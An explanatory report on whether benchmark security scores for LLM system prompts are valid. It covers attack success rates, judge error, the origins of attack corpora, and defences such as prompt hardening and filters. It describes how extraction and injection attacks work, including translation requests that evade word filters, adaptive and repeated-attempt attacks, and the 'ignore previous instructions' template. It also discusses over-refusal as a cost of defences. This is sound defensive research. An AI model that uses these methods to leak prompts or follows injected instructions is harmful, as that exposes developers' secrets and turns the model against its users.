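# The validity of benchmark-based security scores for LLM system prompts

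## System prompts, the attacks on them and how they are scored

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to text. An application built on an LLM, such as a bank's support chat or a coding assistant, normally sends the model a system prompt followed by the user's input. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer writes and the user does not see. It sets the model's role and rules, and sometimes contains secrets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a helpful financial assistant who answers concisely. Prompts in commercial use can be far longer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, gathered some of more than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that an older method of extracting system prompts recovers less as the prompts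 grow longer and more structured.

People try to subvert these applications, so developers and vendors test them. The usual test runs an attack corpus, a collection of known attack texts or scenarios, against the application. A judge, which may be a rule, another model or a person, decides whether each attack succeeded. The share of successes is the attack success rate (ASR). The most common security score, a single figure meant to summarize resistance to attack, is 100% minus the ASR. A score of 99% means only that 99% of the attacks in the test failed. How much more we can infer about the application's security depends on what those attacks were and what defenses they faced.

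### Something to protect, and a protection

A system prompt has two roles in security. The first is as an asset, because its text may contain things the developer wants to keep private. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of OWASP's widely used list of security risks, gives credentials, internal limits, filtering rules and descriptions of user roles as examples. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often system prompts leak. They sent attack queries from open security communities to 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, repeating each query ten times, and 1,064 of the applications leaked their prompts. The leak rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. Every leaked prompt exposed the application's working logic, and 1.6% exposed access secrets. One popular travel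 planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service.

Developers also use the system prompt as a defence. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists the usual methods: adding a safety policy, telling the model never to output the prompt, and telling it to ignore instructions from less trusted sources. About 52% of the leaking applications in the study by Yang and colleagues contained defensive instructions of this sort, so such instructions often fail. This figure doesn't show how much they help, because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

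OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, to keep credentials out of it, and to enforce permissions in ordinary, auditable software outside the model. This is sound advice. Unlike a permission check in ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, a sentence in a system prompt changes how often a model misbehaves, so its effect has to be measured by counting. Such instructions can help. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

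### Four kinds of attack

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), defines a prompt injection as text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of the application or its user because the model fails to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted input. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in, for example to get a translation tool to write computer code. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads during its task, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling any AI that summarises it to answer in rhyme, and a reader who asked for a plain summary would get verse.

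Prompt extraction is an attempt to make the application disclose its system prompt. A harmless example would be a curious customer getting a holiday-planning bot to recite the instructions that make it cheerful. Jailbreaking instead targets the restrictions that the model's maker trained into it. If a model refuses to write a crude insult and a user gets one by presenting it as a line in a play, the user has mildly jailbroken the model, even if there was no system prompt.

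A direct injection that makes a translation tool write computer code, or an extraction that makes a bot recite its instructions, breaks only the application's rules. The indirect injection that produced the rhyming summary also went against the user's wishes, and more serious indirect injections often harm the user. A jailbreak breaks the model maker's rules. The categories overlap because extraction is defined by its goal and injection by its method, and Damianakis and Psounis count the extraction of a confidential system prompt as an injection. An attacker may also use an injection to deliver a jailbreak. The distinction still matters for scoring, because a corpus of harmful requests sent to a bare model contains no developer's instruction to override. The resulting ASR is therefore of very little use in predicting whether the translation tool will stick to translating.

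### Defences, and whose score it is

The easiest defence to apply is prompt hardening, which means rewriting or adding to the system prompt so that the model resists attacks better. A developer may simply forbid disclosure. Related techniques include repeating the trusted instructions and marking where trusted text ends and untrusted text begins, for example by wrapping the user's input in tags. Filters work outside the model. An input filter tries to recognise an attack before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to rank the platform's rules above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives from a tool. In its example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not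 give away answers. When a student asks for the answer anyway, a model that follows the ranking starts factoring the equation instead.

Because these defences stack, a "security score" can describe a model, a particular system prompt or an added defence, and reports do not always make clear which. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released that August, gives scores for the models. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on them directly, without the full set of safeguards used in its products, and described the result as a measure of one layer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also gives scores for a model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On one benchmark of indirect injection, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. This tenfold difference shows why an ASR should be reported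 with the number of attempts.

A tester scores a system prompt by keeping the model fixed and changing the prompt's wording. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models this way, using an automated attacker that learned from its own failures. It found that a plain order not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, while wording that described known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%.

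An added defence needs to be tested against the same model and prompts without it. Otherwise, a vendor who puts a weak filter in front of a well-trained model may credit the filter with the model's own resistance. The test also has to use the kind of attack the defence is claimed to stop. Yang and colleagues tried a leading prompt injection detector on queries meant to extract system prompts, and it caught 38.3% of them. Its designers built it to detect attempts to hijack a model's instructions, and a request to see the prompt often does not look like one.

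### One score from start to finish

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how easily an outsider could copy out a system prompt and how well three defences prevented it. They used 1,704 system prompts from three public datasets. Two, with 1,250 and 254 prompts, hold short role descriptions, such as a fashion adviser or a financial analyst. The third has 200 longer prompts with detailed guidelines. They ran the prompts on five models, all old by now. Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 are small open models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are much larger.

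Three kinds of attack were written by hand. The chain-of-thought attack gives the model step-by-step instructions that end with printing the system prompt. The few-shot attack gives examples of the answer the attacker wants and of answers to avoid. The extended sandwich attack places the request between innocent questions and ends with a reminder about format.

There were also three defences. The instruction defence adds a safety instruction to the system prompt. The sandwich defence, which is unrelated to the sandwich attack, puts safety instructions before and after the system prompt. The filter replaces the model's answer with a stock refusal if the answer contains the whole system prompt or a long enough run of words from it.

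An attack succeeded when the model's answer and the real prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. This is a measure of how close two texts are, with 1 for a perfect match, and whether 0.9 is the right place to draw the line is a separate problem. The ASR is then the share of system prompts that one kind of attack recovered, with one answer counted for each prompt. For Llama-3 and the 200 long prompts, Das and colleagues obtained these rates:

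| Attack | No defence | Instruction defence | Sandwich defence | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 93% | 16.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Few-shot | 67.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Extended sandwich | 84.01% | 16.5% | 1% | 4% |

In the top row, the attack recovered 186 of the 200 prompts from the undefended model, 33 with the instruction defence in place, 10 with the sandwich defence and 1 with the filter. Someone could report that last result alone as a security score of 99.5% for the filter.

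The arithmetic is correct, but the full results contain 135 rates for defended models, and some are much worse. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 leaked no more than 2% of prompts to any attack under any defence, although GPT-4 had leaked as many as 99.21% without one. Gemma-2 still leaked 74.5% of the long prompts with the instruction defence and up to 68% with the sandwich defence. Falcon-3 leaked 78.7% of the 254 short prompts with the instruction defence, only slightly less than the 82% to 85% it leaked with no defence. Even the filter, which held up best across models, let one attack recover 32.28% of those short prompts from Llama-3. The same defence can therefore score anywhere from perfect to very poor, depending on the model it protects.

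Another oddity is that, under the instruction defence, all three attacks have the same ASR for every model and dataset in the study. In seven of the fifteen cases the shared figure is zero, where a tie is unremarkable. In the other eight it is above zero, even though the undefended rates of the three attacks differ by as much as 25.5 percentage points. A single measurement probably fills all three columns in each case. If so, there is less evidence for the instruction defence than there appears to be.

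A bigger limitation is that the study tests only three attacks, although it runs them on a fair range of system prompts (1,704). The 0.5% in the table means that one hand-written attack failed on 199 prompts out of 200, and running it on another 20,000 prompts would not show what a fourth attack might do. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they used only manually designed attacks. The three attacks were also easy for the filter to catch, because they all try to obtain the prompt's exact wording with nothing added, which is what the filter looks for. An answer that gave away the same rules in other words could pass through, and none of the attacks tried to get one. The near-zero figures are good evidence that certain defences stop these three attacks on certain models, but weak evidence about extraction in general.

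### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

A test of this type is close to what researchers call a static evaluation, in which the testers choose the attacks before anyone has built or seen the defence. The team ran the same kinds of attack with and without each defence and did not revise the attacks that failed. OpenAI's August report on GPT-5.6 also includes a static result, a score of 1.000 against known injection attacks hidden in data from connected services. That score does not measure resistance to new attacks.

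An adaptive attack is one that a program or a person revises in response to the defence under test, as real attackers can do after a refusal. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises of the request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search, which explores many branching rewordings, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. Defences that consist only of wording do especially badly once the attacker adapts.

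An ASR also doesn't measure how a defence affects ordinary users. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a defence blocks or spoils. Das and colleagues didn't report one because they tested no legitimate requests, so an application that refused every message would have scored 100% in their test. Yang and colleagues tested how seven defences affected about 5,000 harmless requests. On the model Llama-2, four defences based on wording left substantial leakage, between 5.37 and 6.08 on a scale from 1 to 10. SysVec, which replaces the readable system prompt with learned numbers, reduced leakage to 1.08, but it also reduced the quality of answers to harmless requests to 3.98 out of 10, compared with more than 7 for the wording-based defences.

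Training can make a model more robust with little increase in over-refusal. OpenAI published scores for both robustness and over-refusal, where higher is better. After training, GPT-5 Mini's robustness to conflicting user messages on TensorTrust, a public benchmark, rose from 0.86 to 0.94, while its over-refusal score there fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

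## What a security score claims to measure

Suppose 1% of the attacks in a benchmark succeed against a support bot, and its developer concludes that the system prompt is secure. The conclusion follows only if five further things are true:

1. The attack corpus represents the attacks to come.
2. The judge is right about which attacks succeeded.
3. Nobody fitted the defence to the corpus.
4. Attackers will not change their methods in response to the defence.
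5. The failures that remain are tolerable.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested a filter that withholds any answer containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, 3% of one set of extraction attacks got past it. When the same attacks asked for the reply in another language, 48% did, so a corpus without translation requests would have made the filter look much safer than it was. A developer who keeps rewording a prompt until all fifty attacks in a corpus fail will score 100%, however varied the attacks and accurate the judge. Even a score obtained without such tuning may not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, raised the ASR against two wording-based defences from as low as 1% to above 95%. And even if the true ASR is 1%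 and stays there, that may be too high for a prompt that contains a password, though few people would mind it in a recipe bot.

This report discusses the judge first because the evidence on fitting, new attacks and adaptive attackers also consists of success rates, all of which a judge produced. But we can't tell whether a judge is right without knowing what the score measures.

### The estimate and the estimand

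Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of an imaginary clinical trial in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but anyone who says that the new treatment keeps more people alive is making an inference about patients outside it. Calling the treatment superior also involves judging that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost.

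Like the 65%, an ASR describes what happened in one test and is useful mainly as an estimate of something else. The quantity the tester wants to estimate, called the estimand, is the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds against a certain system. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues use a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts. The success criteria specify which responses an ideal expert would count as successes. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions specify what attackers know and what resources and access they have. In an actual test, the judge stands in for the ideal expert, and a finite list of requests stands in for the distribution of goals.

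Das and colleagues measured the 0.5% for their filter under one such model, with one attack, one answer per prompt, and success defined as a close match to the prompt. A shop with a support bot needs to estimate the risk to its own prompt, from attackers who can try repeatedly and who succeed if they learn its refund rules in any wording. The 0.5% could be a fine estimate of the attack's success rate under the test conditions and still be nearly useless as an estimate of the shop's risk.

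On this account, two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another is incoherent, and enrolling more patients would not fix this. The other is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

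A benchmark's requests can make its score invalid before any answer is judged. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests on political activities in a published set of 160 "harmful" requests. They found that complying would clearly break the relevant OpenAI policy in one case and clearly would not in two, while the other seven were borderline. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something, so a model that answers them looks unsafe without having done anything wrong. A benchmark for system prompts would have the same flaw if it counted a bot's explanation of its purpose as a leak.

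### One attempt or the best of many

Some published comparisons are incoherent because the methods compared had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, had an ASR of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks each next word), had an ASR of 89%. But the first method got one answer per request, while the second got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising. A request that works one time in a hundred will almost certainly work at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages are therefore estimates of different quantities, and the gap between them is not evidence that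 the second method is better.

To isolate the effect of the decoding settings, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the same 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Randomness had made many requests less likely to work, but it had raised others from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the increases matter greatly to an attacker who can keep trying.

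They also sent the 160 published requests, without a jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model 50 times each, with sampling set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The study that published the requests reported 31% for one attempt without a jailbreak and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over simply asking probably came from the extra attempts. These models are old, but comparing results from different numbers of attempts would be just as misleading for new ones.

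Which attack success rate (ASR) is appropriate depends on the attack. The one-attempt ASR suits an injection hidden in an email that an assistant will read once, while the best-of-many ASR suits an attacker at a chat window, who can retry. If one vendor reports 2% after one attempt and another reports 20% after fifteen, those figures don't show that the first product is safer.

Yang and colleagues could not see the true prompts of the 1,200 applications they attacked, so they counted a leak only if a developer confirmed it or if at least seven of ten repeats returned consistent content and two researchers agreed. This rule guards against prompts that the model made up, but it misses leaks that occur only some of the time. A query that extracts the prompt half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 17% chance of succeeding at least seven times.

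### When the judge is wrong

Suppose now that the estimand is clear and the only problem is the judge. Call the true success rate p. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. On average, then:

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, then 200 of every 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge detects 160 of them. The other 9,800 fail, but the judge wrongly counts 98 of those as successes. The measured rate is 258 in 10,000, or about 2.6%. More than a third of the counted successes are false alarms, and without them the measured rate would be 1.6%, which is below the true rate.

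False alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate as a defence improves. If the true rate halves to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 1.8%, and more than half of that is false alarms. A perfect defence would still have a measured ASR of 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the error changes direction, which is about 4.8% for this judge. The measured rate is too high on average below that point and too low above it.

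They also recommend Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, (2.58% − 1%) ÷ 0.79 gives the true rate of 2%. The sensitivity and specificity have to come from a sample of human-labelled answers, and at low success rates a small error in either can change the result a lot. If the sample suggested a specificity of 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.7%. In a sample with 100 labelled failures, one extra false alarm would make that difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the divisor, so the correction is of little use with a judge that is barely better than chance.

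If a judge misses every successful attack, no formula can recover the true attack success rate (ASR) from its measured rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied quality defects, not attacks, in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. It did not use the scores from the model judge, which had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a corpus of 220 conversations, but whose scoring sheet had no suitable category for most of them. Anyone who gets an ASR of zero should therefore give the judge a few answers that are known to contain a leak and see whether it flags them.

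*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate real judges are on jailbreaks. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. A model judge had flagged every answer as harmful, and by the paper's counts the human labelers agreed on only 1,437. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. These results understate how accurate judges are on a typical test, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of such a test and are easy to judge. Since the sample contains only flagged answers, it also cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

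Repeated attempts can inflate an attack's measured success rate, because each one gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even if the judge has a specificity of 99%, a hundred harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure the successes were not just scoring errors.

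Judge errors are especially harmful when they differ between the two systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against both systems exactly half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other. They also cite published results in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave 64% and 36%. A developer who tests a prompt before and after hardening can face the same problem, since hardening can change how the model words its answers.

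### Recognising a leak

Prompt extraction should be easier to judge than a jailbreak, because the tester has the true prompt and can compare the answer with it. But it is hard to decide how much of the prompt an answer must reveal, and in what form, to count as an extraction.

Exact match is the strictest test, but even its definition varies between papers. Das and colleagues require the answer to consist of the system prompt and nothing else, so a complete leak that starts with "Here it is" does not count as a match. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) requires only that every sentence of the prompt appear somewhere in the answer, but its test misses a leak if the capitalization of one letter changes. In *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), "exact match" is a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words two texts share in order.

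The usual measure of that overlap is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The recall version divides the length of that series by the number of words in the prompt, and Jawad and Brunel count a leak if the result is above 0.9. This allows for small changes but not for paraphrase. If a shop's prompt contains the rule "Never offer a discount of more than ten percent" and its bot tells a customer "I can't take over 10% off the price", the customer has learned the rule, but the ROUGE-L score for it is zero.

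Two other methods try to capture meaning. Semantic similarity converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align, usually by cosine similarity. A model judge reads both texts and gives a verdict or a grade. *LeakAgent* (2024) compares all of these with human scores on three answers chosen as illustrations:

| Answer | Human score | ROUGE-L | Semantic similarity | Model judge |
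|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a novelist prompt in the first person | 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Introduces itself as the AI-assisted doctor in its prompt | 0.2 | 0.461 | 0.945 | 0.857 |
| Quotes its prompt inside a longer reply | 1.0 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.950 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, ROUGE-L misses both of the answers that people considered leaks, partly because this version also penalises extra words in the answer. A version that measured only recall would catch the novelist answer, which repeats 52 of the prompt's 57 words in order and so scores 0.91. Semantic similarity does worse, because it gives its highest score to the answer that people thought leaked least, so no cut-off could sort the three correctly. A threshold of 0.9, which Das and colleagues used, would count the doctor's introduction as a successful extraction and miss the direct quotation.

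The human scores are also debatable. The doctor's introduction mentions medical imaging software, physical examinations and laboratory tests, all of which come from the prompt. *LeakAgent* treats this as a model simply following its instructions, but a competitor trying to copy the bot would have learned most of the prompt's contents. Whether this is a leak depends on what the prompt's owner wants to protect. Until the owner decides, the success criteria are undefined and the judge's accuracy is meaningless.

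The choice of measure can greatly change a security score. Jawad and Brunel scored the same answers with ROUGE-L recall and with a model judge that checked for paraphrases. When they sent 22 polite requests for the prompt to an undefended GPT-5-mini, the leak rate was 0% by ROUGE-L and 54% by the model judge, which gives security scores of 100% and 46%. ROUGE-L would also have missed nearly all the translated leaks that got past the five-word filter, because a Portuguese translation shares very few words with an English prompt. The filter would then have looked almost perfect, because both it and ROUGE-L detect copied words.

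This doesn't mean the model judge is the right one to use. Jawad and Brunel also tried a decoy, a false instruction about being a superhero placed before the real prompt. Against one set of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the decoy raised the leak rate from 45% to 51% as measured by ROUGE-L, but lowered it from 42% to 21% as measured by the model judge. So in at least 30% of the trials with the decoy, GPT-4.1-mini returned about nine-tenths of the prompt's words in order and the model judge found no leak, perhaps because the output also included the decoy.

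A grade avoids the need for a cut-off, but an average grade doesn't show how leakage is spread across answers. On the 1-to-10 leakage scale that Yang and colleagues used, an average of 5.5 could mean that every answer gave away about half the prompt, or that half the answers gave away everything and the rest nothing. Which defence scores best also depends on which of their two measures is used. On Llama-2, one of the four wording-based defences had the least leakage of the four by the model-assigned grade but tied for the most by semantic similarity.

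### When one success is enough

Red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, may reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. Getting a bot to recite its system prompt once disproves the claim that it never does. The corpus doesn't have to be representative, and the judge has to be right about only one answer, which a person can check. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from most of their argument. Nasr and colleagues take the related view that evaluators can never prove a defence is robust and can only try hard to break it and fail.

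The reply is right about successful attacks. A developer who finds one way to extract a password should remove the password from the prompt, whatever the attack success rate (ASR). But the reply doesn't help a vendor who reports that 99% of attacks failed, or a developer who picks the version of a prompt with the lower ASR. Both rely on how often attacks succeed, and a single success can't show whether that rate is one in ten or one in a million.

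## How the attacks in a benchmark are chosen

People write the attacks in a benchmark, usually to beat a particular model and often for a reward, and other people later decide which ones to keep. Either step can greatly change the score of the same system.

### Attacks from a game

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player guards a virtual bank account with a prompt. The prompt consists of an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, and the model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. An attacker picks an account and, without seeing its prompt, types some text, which the game inserts between the two instructions. If the model grants access, the attacker takes some of the owner's money.

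Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from TensorTrust's first eight months. The defending model was GPT-3.5 Turbo in 78% of the attacks on other players, and Claude Instant or PaLM 2 in nearly all the rest. Attackers succeeded in 7.9% of all attacks on other players. A successful attacker took 10% of the defender's balance, or 5% if the defence had no closing instruction, while a failed attack earned the defender a small sum. OpenAI's published TensorTrust scores for GPT-5 Mini therefore concern attacks that players devised in 2023 and early 2024 against much weaker models.

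The game's rules affected which attacks spread. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their account, so the victim of a successful attack also got a working copy of it. Chen and colleagues matched each attack a player received with attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had not reached that player. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the matched attacks. Near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but went on, earned the attacker nothing, and players reused them about as rarely as outright failures. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks in the sample (attacks that made the model grant access without the code), the attacker had received the text before first using it.

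An attack may therefore be common in the records because it scored well in this game and other players copied it. Toyer and colleagues saw this happen in waves. Most players began by asking for access. Later they took up a role-play about a talking door, and later still a rare word that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat. A corpus from the first week would have had very different contents from one collected in the ninth.

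Le, Goh and Tang argue in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) that such games should not be primary benchmarks, because players are solving a puzzle, such as making a model print a fixed phrase. A filter could learn to recognise the style of the game and still miss a real attempt to steal data. Toyer and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tried several strategies from the game on real applications and found that these made the applications easier to attack. Games can therefore supply ideas for attacks, but there is no reason to think that each kind of attack is as common in real use as it is in a game.

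### Attacks from competitions

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest at an academic conference. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret string in its system prompt, and then tried to break one another's defences. Every defence was broken at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 chats. These chats are unusually relevant to prompt hardening because the attackers faced system prompts that other people were trying to protect, and could continue a conversation over several turns. But an attack counted as a success only if it extracted the secret string, even if it got the model to paraphrase all its other instructions.

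LLMail-Inject was a public indirect injection competition in which entrants tried to hijack an email assistant with a live defence and could revise their attacks as they went. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition yielded 208,095 different attacks but had only four scenarios, which fixed the attacker's goals. According to Damianakis and Psounis, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded for LLMail-Inject and the SaTML contest.

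The rules of a competition can also exclude attacks that would do real damage. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 8,648 successful attacks are a good collection of stealthy ones. But an entrant got no credit for making an agent send money to the wrong account in full view of the user, even though the money would still have been sent.

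### Attacks that testers copy, write or generate

Copying existing attacks takes fewer resources than running a contest. Yang and colleagues copied attacks for LeakBench, the benchmark they used to compare seven defences against prompt extraction. They took queries from open security communities, hand-written attacks from earlier papers and combinations of those attacks. They also took queries from PLeak, a method that automatically optimises the wording of an attack. PLeak's developers had shown that these queries worked on commercial applications. The attacks therefore had many authors, who had different targets and motives and no common reward.

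Copied attacks are already public, and the people who build defences read the same papers. One of the hand-written attacks in LeakBench comes from the paper that introduced SysVec, which is also one of the seven defences. Le and colleagues make the related complaint that popular community collections repeat a few old templates, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Many filters already detect these templates, so they get high scores that do not carry over to newer attacks.

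Other testers write their attacks from a list of categories. Scale AI describes an in-house team that worked from a detailed taxonomy of attacks and harms. The team wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting a specific model. A colleague who had not written any of the prompts or seen any of the models' responses then chose which to include. The writers were not trying to break a particular system, so their corpus should not favour one model over another. But writers who get no feedback from a model cannot tell whether an attack is effective, so a high security score may mean only that the attacks were weak.

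PromptArmor, a security company, uses an automated pipeline to create the attacks in *FrontierBreach*. The pipeline adapts real attack chains found by the company's researchers and plants them in tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. These include tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Across the first 21 models tested, the attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. Rates on the leaderboard range from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The leaderboard gives "k=5", which apparently means five runs of each test.

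The company had a stake in the result, although no human attacker was competing for a prize. It advertises FrontierBreach as having the leading ASR on frontier models from every provider, and it criticises other benchmarks for using attacks that no longer succeed on these models. A company that promotes its benchmark on a high ASR has a reason to keep the attacks that work. The 34.9% figure doesn't estimate how often a typical attack on an office agent succeeds, though it may fairly measure how models handle the attacks in the benchmark.

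Le and colleagues also generated their attacks, using a program in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote attacks on public-service chatbots, judged the results and refined the wording. This produced 159 attacks, which they mixed with 770 legitimate requests from real traffic. The attacks are newer than the templates Le and colleagues criticise and target real chatbots, but they are limited to what GPT-4o can devise and recognise, because it both wrote and judged them.

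### What the filters take out

Most recorded attacks failed, and benchmark builders usually discard the failures. Toyer and colleagues built their hijacking benchmark from the first 127,000 attacks in the game, all made against GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept texts that had worked on at least one account, but dropped any that players had used against only one account, because they assumed these would not transfer to other defences. This left 1,586 suspected hijacks. They paired these at random with good-quality defences and kept a pair only if the attack worked on at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). After they checked these by hand, 775 pairs remained. A similar process produced 569 pairs for prompt extraction.

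These filters make sense for a hard test that works on many models. But dropping texts that players used only once also drops attacks written for one particular defence, which a developer with a valuable system prompt has good reason to fear. Because each attack had to fool at least two of three reference models, those models' ASRs on the finished benchmark must average at least two-thirds if they respond as they did during filtering. A new model with an ASR of 50% would then look safer than the average of the three, even if it were just as easy to break with attacks from outside the benchmark.

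Some benchmarks keep a far smaller share of the attacks they collect. *Breaking Agent Backbones* also collected its attacks through a game, on the grounds that fixed datasets are too weak and manual red teaming is too hard to scale. Lakera, the vendor behind the work, reports in *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark* that 0.1% of the collected attacks went into the final benchmark. Lakera calls these the most representative examples, but also says it needed a huge collection to find sufficiently powerful ones. Choosing representative attacks and choosing powerful ones are different aims, because if nearly all attacks fail, the most powerful 0.1% cannot be typical of the rest.

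LeakBench has a separate set of 200 queries for each of three open models, which Yang and colleagues call model-specific sets. Fitting the attacks to the model is a sensible way to test every model seriously, and it does no harm when comparing two defences on the same model. But it complicates comparisons between models, because if a defence leaks more on Llama-3.1 than on Mistral, the difference may come from the model or from the queries.

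Licensing also affects which attacks a benchmark includes. For PICorpus, a merged collection of public prompt injection datasets, Damianakis and Psounis accepted only the twenty datasets that were under the MIT licence, so that they could redistribute the collection. The raw records of Gandalf, another game about attacking models, contain more than 40 million submissions, but its owner, Lakera, keeps them private. Damianakis and Psounis note that PICorpus has too much English and that its indirect attacks lean towards email assistants. An English-heavy corpus could easily have missed the translated leaks that got past Jawad and Brunel's five-word filter.

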